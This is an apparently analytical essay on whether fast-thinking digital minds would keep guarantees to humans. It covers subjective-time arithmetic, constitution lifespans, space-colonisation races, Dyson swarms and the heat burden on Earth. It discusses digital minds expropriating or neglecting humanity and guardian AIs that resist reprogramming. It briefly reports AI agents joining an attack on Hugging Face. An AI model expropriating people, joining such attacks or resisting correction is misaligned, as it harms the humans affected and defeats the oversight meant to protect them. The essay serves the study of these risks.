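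Bryan Caplan, on Econlib, used similar reasoning against Hanson's hope that emulations would treat humans as retirees. He supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Since emulations would live through millennia in one human year, he put the chance of expropriation at about 40% a year. His 40% figure requires about 100 generations a year. If emulations lived through 1,000 years in one human year, with a new generation every 25, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be 18%, but expropriation would still be more likely than not within four years. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the short era of emulations.

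### Why a thousand times human speed

The factor of 1,000 is Hanson's estimate of the typical speed of emulations, and he bases it more on economics than on physics. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he estimates that hardware costs should stay proportional to speed up to roughly a million times human speed, if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals cross a circuit board at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even if a computer needed 10,000 of these steps to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain.

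Most emulations would have little reason to buy that much speed. Their training goes out of date as the economy changes, so they would want to fit a whole career into the time the economy takes to double. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson put the doubling time at about a month and the career at about a century of thought. Fitting a century into a month requires thinking 1,200 times as fast as a human, which he rounds to 1,000. Another chapter, *Variations*, puts the common speed within a factor of four of that, between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The common speed may fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

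On Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects emulations that lead or negotiate to run faster than their colleagues, because the faster mind in an argument can out-think the slower one. He expects emulations that often talk to humans to run at close to human speed.

The career argument depends on minds becoming inflexible with age, as human brains do, so we can infer little from it about an AI that its owners can keep retraining. Hanson also expected emulations to arrive well before other kinds of human-level AI, which he thought would take centuries at past rates of progress. Recent progress has made that order look doubtful. A factor of 1,000 is therefore a useful round number for calculations, but it isn't a forecast for digital minds in general.

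### How small the risk would have to be

Suppose a guarantee has a constant chance *h* of failing in each year of digital thought. If *f* is the speed-up factor, the chance that the guarantee lasts *T* calendar years is:

e^(−*h* × *f* × *T*)

The assumption of constant risk has some historical support. Anders Sandberg told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that civilisations seem to have a half-life and that their risk of collapse doesn't rise with age.

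If minds run 1,000 times faster than humans, 50 calendar years amount to 50,000 years of thought. For the guarantee to have an even chance of lasting that long, *h* can be at most about 0.0014%. The table gives the same calculation for Hanson's range of speeds.

| Speed-up factor | Calendar length of 19 years of thought | Highest yearly risk for an even chance of lasting 50 calendar years | Highest yearly risk for a 99% chance |
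|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 years | 1 in 72 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 250 | 4 weeks | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 4,000 | 42 hours | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 20 million |

The yearly risks are per year of digital thought. In Elkins and colleagues' study, even the sturdier constitutions, which had fairly easy amendment rules, had a risk of about 0.7% a year. If digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than humans, the guarantee would need a yearly risk about 500 times lower than that to have an even chance of lasting 50 calendar years.

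These figures could be too pessimistic, because some guarantees are stronger than others and the weak ones fail early. Suppose half of all guarantees have a 1% risk of failure per year of thought and the other half have a risk of one in a million. After one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, almost none of the weak guarantees would remain, but 99.9% of the strong ones would. After 50 calendar years, 95% of the strong ones would remain. If conditions stayed the same, humans would find out within a year which kind they had. But conditions can change after a long reassuring period. The Huguenots kept their right to worship for 56 years after losing their armies, which would be about three weeks at 1,000 times human speed.

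### Mars becomes a distant province

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) points out that communication already runs close to the speed of light, while computing is still many orders of magnitude from its physical limits. Faster minds would therefore experience longer delays. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a message to the other side of the Earth takes about a minute of subjective time and one to the Moon takes 21 minutes. A message to Mars takes between 2 and 15 days, depending on the planets' positions, so getting a reply could take a month. A seven-month spacecraft trip to Mars would last nearly 600 subjective years.

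Sandberg observes that an empire can't function if a rebellious province has time to entrench itself before troops arrive from the capital. Faster minds could rebel sooner, but the troops would travel barely any faster. If a government on Earth sent police the same day it learned that digital minds on Mars had begun to seize human settlements there, the seizers would have almost six centuries of subjective time to prepare before the police arrived. Any force that could protect the settlers would have to be on Mars already, and after a few calendar years of such slow contact with Earth, it might have loyalties of its own. Sandberg notes that states have often coped with distance by giving local governors the power to act quickly, but then the settlers' safety would depend on the governor.

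Speed could also keep digital minds from spreading out. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of one another. Physical travel would also seem very slow to them, which he expects to hugely discourage space travel. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that emulations would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. A few crowded cities might find it easier to agree on a guarantee for humans than scattered colonies would, but an upheaval in any one of them would affect a large share of all digital minds.

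### Causes that don't speed up

Many causes of upheaval depend on the physical world. Rebels need weapons and energy, and factories take time to build however fast their managers think. Sandberg notes that large machines respond slowly even to fast controllers. Caplan similarly objected to Hanson's forecast that the economy would double monthly, arguing that planning rules, regulation and scarce resources would slow growth. If he is right, economic shocks would also reach politics more slowly. And as long as humans vote, own companies and staff governments, part of politics will move at human speed.

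But digital minds might be able to overthrow one another without building weapons or anything else. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks a digital population can replace it, keep the hardware intact, and use the conquered economy.

Death is another source of political change that digital minds might avoid. Caplan estimated an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia, though Sandberg disagrees (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). If the minds that made the promise to humans stayed in charge, no later generation could complain that it had never agreed to it. This is plausible for AIs that can keep working indefinitely. But Hanson's emulations would retire after about a century of thought, so a new generation would take over roughly every month. He expects most workers to be at least 50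 years old subjectively, and older minds to be more trusting and less inclined to crime. He is less sure about war, since age and poverty would have opposite effects.

Faster thought could also help digital minds settle disputes before they turn violent. Sandberg puts the flight time of a missile at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just enough for an emergency phone call, and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Digital diplomats thinking 1,000 times faster than humans would experience these as three weeks and three and a half days. The extra time might prevent a war over a misunderstanding. It would help less if the diplomats were waiting for a satellite picture, which would arrive no sooner, and equally fast generals would have the same time to plan an attack.

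### A century of change in a decade

Technological change could accelerate even if most political decisions stayed in human hands. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world could make a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate the disruption by imagining the last century's ideas, discoveries and inventions arriving that quickly. In a post introducing the paper, they say they would expect this pace even if AI never sped up its own development, the computing power available for AI stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly.

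Even a tenfold acceleration would be hard for human institutions to handle. A government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of new technology. Forethought, in its summary of the paper, warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are possible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts. A guarantee to humans is probably one of these, because humans will have the most bargaining power early on.

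### Dating a promise

Suppose digital minds think a thousand times faster than humans, and the law forbids anyone to repeal the guarantee without twenty years' notice. If the law counts years as digital minds experience them, the notice period lasts about a week on the calendar, and some humans could miss it. If it counts calendar years, digital minds experience a wait of 20,000 years, about four times the length of recorded history. Many of them would probably see such a long wait as a reason to ignore the law.

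Shulman told 80,000 Hours that countries might need to hold elections more often if technological change became ten or a hundred times faster. A society of minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would have to vote every 35 hours to keep four years of thinking time between elections, which would be too often for humans to follow or organize campaigns.

Subjective time is also easier to manipulate than calendar time. A lineage could run one clerk at a million times human speed and claim that a century-long waiting period had ended in under an hour. Calendar time is therefore the safer basis for payments to humans, who need to eat every day, and for any notice they must receive.

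Penalties need to come quickly in the offender's subjective time. Suppose a lineage thinks 1,000 times faster than humans and cares 1% less about a loss for each year of thought before it happens. A fine due one calendar year after a theft would count for about 1/23,000 of its face value, while a fine due the next day would count for 97%. A court that took a calendar year to reach a verdict would hardly deter such a lineage.

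Sandberg argues that an organisation's identity is threatened by how much it changes, not by how much time passes. By that reasoning, the law could require a review of the guarantee whenever the digital population had grown tenfold, rather than on a date set in either kind of year. Shulman similarly suggests tying the frequency of elections to the pace of technological change.

### Guardians that can keep up

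If digital minds ran about a thousand times faster than humans, a person who read the news every morning would learn of nearly three years of digital events at a time. Humans would need representatives that think as fast as the digital minds being monitored. Bostrom and Shulman suggest guardian AIs to protect people from highly persuasive systems. Exact copies of a committed mind could also act as treaty bots that defend minority rights.

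If the hardware a mind needs grows in proportion to its speed, a guardian that runs 1,000 times faster than a human needs as much hardware as 1,000 human-speed minds. Giving each of eight billion people their own guardian would take as much hardware as eight trillion human-speed minds. If humans held 0.01% of all hardware, they could do this only if the total were enough to run 80 quadrillion human-speed minds. If they shared a million guardians instead, the total could be 8,000 times smaller.

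Humans would also have to trust the guardians' judgement. Stock exchanges use simple automatic rules, called circuit-breakers, to halt trading when prices move too sharply. Sandberg warns that these stop only the events their designers described in advance, and can create a false sense of security. A rule that froze any sudden transfer of human land would stop a seizure but not a tax that took 3% a year. A guardian able to recognize both would need broad discretion, which humans would find hard to monitor. The guardian would think for 500 years during a six-month audit, and its views could change in that time. Restoring it every day to a state that humans had already audited would cut this to under three years, but it would then need good records to understand longer disputes.

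Shulman thinks AI police and soldiers should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because refusal is useless if a usurper can rewrite whoever refuses. He wants several political factions to audit their motives jointly and a large supermajority to approve them. Applied to guardians, this advice would prevent one ambitious lineage from corrupting them. It wouldn't help if the supermajority turned against humans, since it could then replace the guardians legally.

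Humans might have allies in retired emulations, which would run at about human speed because running slowly is cheap. Hanson's warning about instability applies to these emulations as much as to humans, so they would have a reason to help pay for guardians that protected both groups.

### Which clock political risk follows

The number of upheavals in a human lifetime depends on what causes them. The table gives rough estimates based on the nineteen-year median lifespan of constitutions, assuming that the risk of a constitution ending depends on a single measure of time.

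| If the risk follows | Constitutions ending during an 80-year human life |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3 |
| Technological change, with one decade that contains a century's progress | 6 |
| Economic growth, until digital minds use all the Sun's output | 24 |
| Digital thought, at a factor of 1,000 | 2,900 |

The third row uses an economic doubling time of 15 years, which Hanson gives on Overcoming Bias as today's rate, so 19 years contain 1.3 doublings. Energy use can double about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's output. The economy grew more slowly for much of the period since 1789, and it could also grow by using energy more efficiently, so 24 is probably too low.

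The real risk probably follows several clocks at once. Suppose that a share *s* of the historical risk comes from things that speed up with thought, such as arguments, plots and changes of opinion, while the rest keeps to the calendar. The risk per calendar year is then the historical risk multiplied by:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *f*

If digital minds run 1,000 times faster than humans and *s* is 1%, upheavals become eleven times as frequent, and half of all constitutions end within two years. Even if *s* is 0.1%, upheavals become twice as frequent. The objection that politics depends on factories and harvests should therefore reassure humans only if it is almost entirely right, or if faster diplomacy also prevents many upheavals.

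There is little evidence about the size of *s*. Constitutions have not lasted as long since the First World War, when technology and communications were advancing faster, but the wars could explain the difference. OpenAI's agents went from mostly holding back to mostly joining the attack on Hugging Face within hours, which suggests that opinion, at least, can change faster when minds run faster. Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving populations of AI agents the same agreements and slow-growing resources, running some faster than others, and recording whether agreements broke down after a similar number of hours or a similar amount of thought. A guarantee as durable as a typical constitution would last about a week if political risk depends on the amount of thought, and about nineteen years if it depends on calendar time.

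## Physical and economic calculations about expansion into space

Physicists can estimate how much energy a lineage could collect, and how far it could spread, without knowing anything about its politics. Faster thought doesn't change the Sun's output or the distance to the stars. These estimates matter for promises made on Earth because nearly everything digital minds could ever use is beyond it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could grow far larger than every society without it, leaving the others powerless in a conflict.

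They think rivals may be more likely to race for that position than to fight a destructive war immediately. Suppose two lineages are equally strong, and one begins mining asteroids and doubles in size every year while the other stays the same. After ten years the first is about 1,000 times as large as the second. A war that would have ruined it at the start would now use up a tiny part of its wealth, so it could coerce its neighbour with little loss. Humans under the guarantee might live safely through the race and then lose everything once someone had won it.

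### Whether one power could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this for countries. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI can do all work, output can go into building more workers, who produce more output, and a larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. The essay's simplest equation for this is

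*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how fast output grows. If two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1 and *k* is 0.01, the ratio of their outputs reaches 3 to 1 after 25 years and 11 to 1 after 45.

However, countries trade with one another, which makes them grow more like a single economy. A leader with less than half of world output couldn't leave other countries behind if they traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, it would have about 70%.

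The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that a leader has to invent each technology, while those behind can steal it, buy it or take it apart to copy it. The essay expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad, so much of the new machinery would end up in other countries. It concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the same disagreement over whether an early lead in AI would fade as rivals imitated it or become permanent. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks would dwindle once no human knew the secrets, so even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could pull away if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

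A lineage of like-minded copies could keep secrets more easily than a country full of competing firms. Forethought makes a similar point about a single company with a monopoly on advanced AI. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machinery that could copy itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The essay says machines probably wouldn't copy themselves that fast immediately after human-level AI arrives, but that this is more plausible after AI has rapidly improved its own software.

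Excluding others also sets a precedent. If 51 of a hundred equal traders leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This resembles Assadi's argument that robbing humans would frighten other owners. The essay's replies weaken both arguments, because a group united by an ideology may not expect to split, and its members might be able to commit to never excluding one another.

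Expansion into space makes an early lead harder to reverse. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once there is little left to invent, the others catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system before then, its lead becomes permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Even if each power took only a share proportional to its economy, it would matter a great deal who upheld the guarantee when the claims were made. A group with 99% of the economy could keep 99% of the solar system, whether or not it upheld the guarantee.

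The larger side in a conflict doesn't always win. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* would fear a far more intelligent rival on Earth even while controlling a vast array of solar collectors in space. But humans couldn't count on being the more intelligent side. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of building American dominance in AI, so governments evidently have a motive to race for dominance even without digital minds.

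### The law above the atmosphere

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main law on the subject, bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. It doesn't clearly settle whether a company may own what it digs up there. According to the Brookings Register editorial *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025), the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have licensing systems for space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. No global body has clear authority over the matter, and the major space powers never adopted the Moon Agreement of 1979, an attempt at a shared framework.

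The editorial adds that nobody has a viable business model for extracting resources in space and selling them on Earth. This may be why the gap has done little harm so far. Digital minds wouldn't need to bring anything back, since they could turn an asteroid into computers where they found it.

The treaty has other weaknesses for this purpose. Its parties are states, so a lineage could commit to it only through a government. A state can withdraw on a year's notice, which fast digital minds would experience as centuries. The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight anyone may collect, because in 1967 nobody could collect enough for it to matter.

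Bostrom and Shulman want governments to supplement the treaty, partly so that rivals don't cut corners on AI safety in a rush for space. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes an international understanding of the treaty that would help prevent lock-in. It cites the satellite organisation Intelsat as an example of how provisional deals can work. Intelsat started with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later and took another four. An interim agreement on space might likewise be easier to reach, but it would be risky for humans because they would probably have less bargaining power by the time it was renegotiated.

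### Why the frontier might spend everything on spreading

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what could happen if nobody made any rules. In his model, ships called seeds land at "oases", such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own towards oases further out. The number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

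*R* is the resources the colony has accumulated by launch, *C* is the resources needed to build and launch one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. A faster or tougher seed has a higher *C*.

Suppose colonies at the very front average two surviving seeds each. They could launch their seeds a little sooner or faster and still leave one successor. Any lineage that did so would pull ahead and become the new front. This would repeat until *G* had fallen to one and no lineage could speed up further and still replace itself. A front-line colony may grow enormously, but it must put all that growth into launches, nearly all of which fail. A colony that kept some resources for music, or for people at home, would fall behind.

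If the risk per light year is constant, making seeds twice as tough reduces the number needed to its square root. If it took a trillion ordinary seeds to produce one survivor, it would take only a million seeds that were twice as tough, or a thousand that were twice as tough again. Colonists at the front would therefore pay up to a million times as much per seed for the first improvement.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony decides for itself and that the wave travels long enough for selection to work. Above all, he assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. He thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The things he says he left out include property rights, other forms of coordination between colonies, and slower waves of colonists with different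 values. Lineages that cared about humans might form such a wave and live on what the first one had left. If they travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have covered about half its volume at any given time.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome of expansion into space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Without that coordination, he expects ruthless expansion.

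### Six hours of sunlight

Hanson's ships hop from one oasis to the next, which gives selection many generations to act. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, found that a civilization might not need these hops. They imagined a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, powering launchers that send probes straight to other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself and a rocket for stopping. The table gives the number of reachable galaxies and how long the swarm would have to run to launch a probe to each, with spares for losses on the way.

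| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time with a 30-gram machine | Time with a 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title therefore depend on a machine that weighs about as much as a few acorns, and acorns are one of the natural examples behind the estimate. The 500-tonne figure comes from a very cautious 1980 design. Even so, 11,400 years is short compared with the journeys, which would take up to billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, so their largest figure is about a fifth of the 20 billion used in the earlier estimate of 113 doublings, which makes a difference of about two doublings.

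Robots would take Mercury apart to build the swarm. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, turn rock into more collectors and use the extra power to mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years, on assumptions that include five years to process each batch of material.

After arriving in a galaxy, each probe would launch others towards the galaxy's stars, so lineages could claim nearly every reachable star within two or three generations. That leaves few rounds for selection, and a norm might only have to survive being copied a few times before no stars were left to claim. Selection could still continue afterwards if lineages competed for places already claimed.

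### Races between neighbours

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks how much a lineage would burn in order to go faster. If it turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, with perfect conversion of matter into energy, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

√(1 − *f*²)

At *f* = 60% the probes travel at 80% of light speed, and at 27% they reach 96%. Beyond that, even large sacrifices add little speed, and dust and radiation eventually limit how fast the probes can go. Sandberg therefore doubts that settling space would waste much of it. He warns, however, that bad ground rules could change this, since nobody could enforce new ones after the settlers lost contact.

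His results are less reassuring about who wins. If two groups leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to all the same targets at higher speed and arrive first everywhere. Under the strategy-stealing argument, by contrast, a player with 1% of the resources can expect 1% of the future. Upholders with 99% of the resources could take every target if they pooled those resources, but if they were divided into 99 separate lineages, a single dissenter slightly richer than any one of them could beat them all.

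A poorer group might still win by surprise. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends ships directly to a target 200 light years away, which takes 240 years. Its slower rival would need 361 years to go directly, but could arrive after 214 years by first gathering resources from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, so losing would have been its own mistake. Once both sides reach the highest possible speed, the winner is decided by chance, and sending more probes improves a side's odds.

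Jordan Stone, in comments on the forum LessWrong, worries that a superpower could reach other stars while everyone else has little say. Other countries couldn't credibly threaten a mutually destructive war to get half the galaxy, because few leaders would risk their own country for it. Humans among digital minds would have even less to threaten with.

### The price of leaving Earth alone

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.54 × 10^−10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Calculating the share from Earth's radius and distance from the Sun gives the same answer. The 0.01% guarantee, applied to the Sun's output, would entitle humans to about 220,000 times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun.

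The next table gives rough estimates of the sunlight that reaches Earth as a fraction of all the energy digital minds use, which falls as the digital economy grows. The calculation starts from humanity's present energy use, about 2 × 10^13 watts.

| Energy that digital minds use | Doublings from present human use | Earth's sunlight as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| As much as all the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | All of it |
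| 1% of the Sun's output | 37 | 1 part in 22 million |
| The whole of the Sun's output | 44 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| The starlight of the Milky Way | 79 | 1 part in 60 billion billion |

Restraint would therefore be hardest while most industry is still on Earth. Digital minds would reach another limit, heat, long before they used all of Earth's sunlight, because almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat.

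At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 1.3 × 10^14 square metres and reflects roughly 30%, so it absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Six doublings of present energy use would release 1.3 × 10^15 watts, about 1% of the sunlight absorbed. The last column uses the rule that the temperature at which a planet radiates, now about 255 kelvins for Earth, rises with the fourth root of the energy it takes in. The column leaves out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that would probably add to the warming.

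| Doublings of present energy use on Earth | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Simple estimate of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 8 | 4% | 2.6 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 10 °C |

These figures apply to nuclear power and to power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, though dark panels on bright land would absorb more sunlight than the land did. If the digital economy doubled every year, it could go from the first row to the last in a decade. Computers can work in heat that would kill people, so digital minds might have no selfish reason to stop at six degrees of warming.

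They could move the growth off the planet instead. Going from one square kilometre of panels on Mercury to a complete swarm requires about 55 doublings. If the expansion takes 31 years, each doubling takes about seven months. A lineage that left half its starting equipment unused for the sake of humans would fall behind by one doubling, or about seven months. If it left a tenth unused, it would fall behind by about a month.

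A month's delay matters little over intergalactic distances. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, a ship can make up for leaving a year late by flying faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. But a neighbour that started equally rich and spared nothing would be ahead throughout the building of the swarm. If the richer side does arrive first everywhere, even a month could decide the race. The loss from sparing Earth therefore depends less on the size of the universe than on whether a nearby rival has promised to do the same.

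### The homeland behind the wave

In Hanson's model, colonists with frontier values wouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home had begun to slow. By then they would have used up whatever supported fast growth, which at the start of the wave would include Earth's factories, mines and power supply. This implies that humans would face the greatest danger before the colonists left.

After the colonization wave moved outward, the homeland might be quiet. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the front, and those who did would be in a hurry to follow. They would ignore anything that took too long to exploit, as a fast fire leaves thick trunks standing. If humans survived the departure, the remaining colonists might not think them worth the time. Hanson suggests this could explain why we see so much unused matter and starlight, which could mean that a wave passed long ago. He admits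 that the unused resources could exist without such a wave, since life may just be rare.

Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences would spare Earth just because it receives so little of the Sun's output. He compares Earth's share to $77.18 out of $170 billion, and points out that Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, won't send a stranger $77.18 merely because he can afford it. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another version of the essay, limits the prediction to superintelligences that don't care about us. The lineages in the century-long example do care, at least at first. Because Earth's share is so small, even a weak concern for humans would be enough for them to leave Earth its sunlight.

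### How a spared Earth could become unlivable

Leaving Earth its sunlight is more complicated than Yudkowsky's fraction suggests. The collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. For the Sun's whole face to be visible from Earth, the swarm would need a gap about 850,000 km wide that moved with the Earth, and most of the light passing through it would miss the planet. By a rough calculation, the gap would let out one part in 74,000 of the Sun's output, about 30,000 times what Earth receives. That is still only about a seventh of the 0.01% guarantee, and collectors further out could catch part of it.

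A gap in the swarm would not be enough, because the swarm would radiate the light it caught as heat, and about as much energy would flow outwards past Earth's orbit as does today. If Earth received both full sunlight through the gap and this heat, it would take in roughly twice its present energy and, by the same simple rule, warm by almost 50 °C. The builders would have to aim their heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it. Humans would then depend on others for continuous maintenance, and a lineage could kill them merely by neglecting it, without touching anything they owned.

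Accidents are another danger. Armstrong and Sandberg note that the collectors would need careful coordination to avoid colliding. Half of Mercury's mass would go into them, so if a billionth of that mass broke loose, it would create 165 billion tonnes of wreckage. Some of it could cross Earth's orbit, particularly if lineages fought over the swarm.

A lineage of digital minds that wanted the most computing possible might prefer to dismantle the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. The lineage could replace Earth's sunlight with a fusion lamp. Fusing about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second would supply as much light as Earth gets now, and doing so for a billion years would use about one part in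 200 million of Jupiter's mass. The difficulty would be that people on Earth would depend on a lamp that someone else could switch off.

### Attack and defence

Even a well-maintained Earth would need protection from lineages that had made no promise. Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that defenders would usually have the advantage between civilizations that have settled whole galaxies, though he warns that he isn't a physicist. One argument for this view, given in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), is that an invading ship must carry fuel to slow down, and needs still more energy at launch to accelerate that fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram machine from 80% of light speed takes a fusion rocket about 450,000 times as heavy. This argument doesn't apply to attackers that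 only want to destroy their target, because they don't need to slow down.

Lasers give no warning, because no signal can arrive before the beam does. But 80,000 Hours' *War in space* explains why they would miss targets that move unpredictably. Someone firing from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but the attacker couldn't predict the positions of habitats and fleets that change course.

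This is bad for humans on Earth, because the planet can't move out of a beam's way. An attacker at a star four light years away could easily predict Earth's position when the beam arrived. Digital minds could scatter among moving habitats, but people could not do so without giving up much of what the guarantee was meant to preserve.

An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to Millidge's physics, including an error of ten orders of magnitude in how widely a beam spreads, but says the conclusion that defenders have the advantage may still hold. *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman's article in a United States military journal, argues that progress in weapons, in moving equipment around space and in tracking objects favours whoever strikes first. Both could be right, because Millidge writes about war between galaxies and Goodman about war among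 today's satellites. Humans who stayed on Earth while rival lineages industrialized the solar system would be in a situation much closer to the one Goodman describes.

In his analysis of races to claim resources in space, Sandberg assumes that no group can seize what another has claimed. The owner could burn its resources instead of surrendering them, leaving the invader with nothing for its effort. This threat deters only invaders that want the resources, and it suits an owner with nothing fragile on its territory. A lineage protecting humans would have to threaten to destroy its resources along with the people it had promised to keep safe.

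Those who disagree about such wars also disagree about whether to go into space at all. An essay in Nautilus argues from evolutionary biology and international relations that settling the universe could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls that picture of conflict largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent settlement. Distance would protect humans living elsewhere if Earth were lost, but it would only delay the dangers that concern Stone, which spread by themselves from one star system to another.

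### Firm numbers and guessed motives

The figures for Earth's share of sunlight and the heat from six doublings rest on long-established physical measurements. The launch estimates depend on machines that nobody has built, but they leave a very large margin for error. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would need about 17 million times as much energy but would still take less time than farming has existed.

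Hanson's conclusion follows from his equations only if no one can enforce a claim to an empty star system. Physics partly supports this assumption, since police can't overtake ships that are already near the speed of light. But settlers could also agree on claims before they left, or build probes that respected them, and we can only guess at whether they would want to. We also have to guess whether Sandberg's richer group, which could take every target, would choose to share.

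The physical calculations are least useful for predicting whether anyone would leave the gap in the swarm. A lineage that left it would give up one part in 74,000 of its sunlight and would have to keep its heat off the Earth. It could do this forever if it valued humans even slightly, but would otherwise have no reason to start. The calculations do show that a sincere promise would be hardest to keep in the years when Earth still held most of the industry and a rival was only a few months behind.
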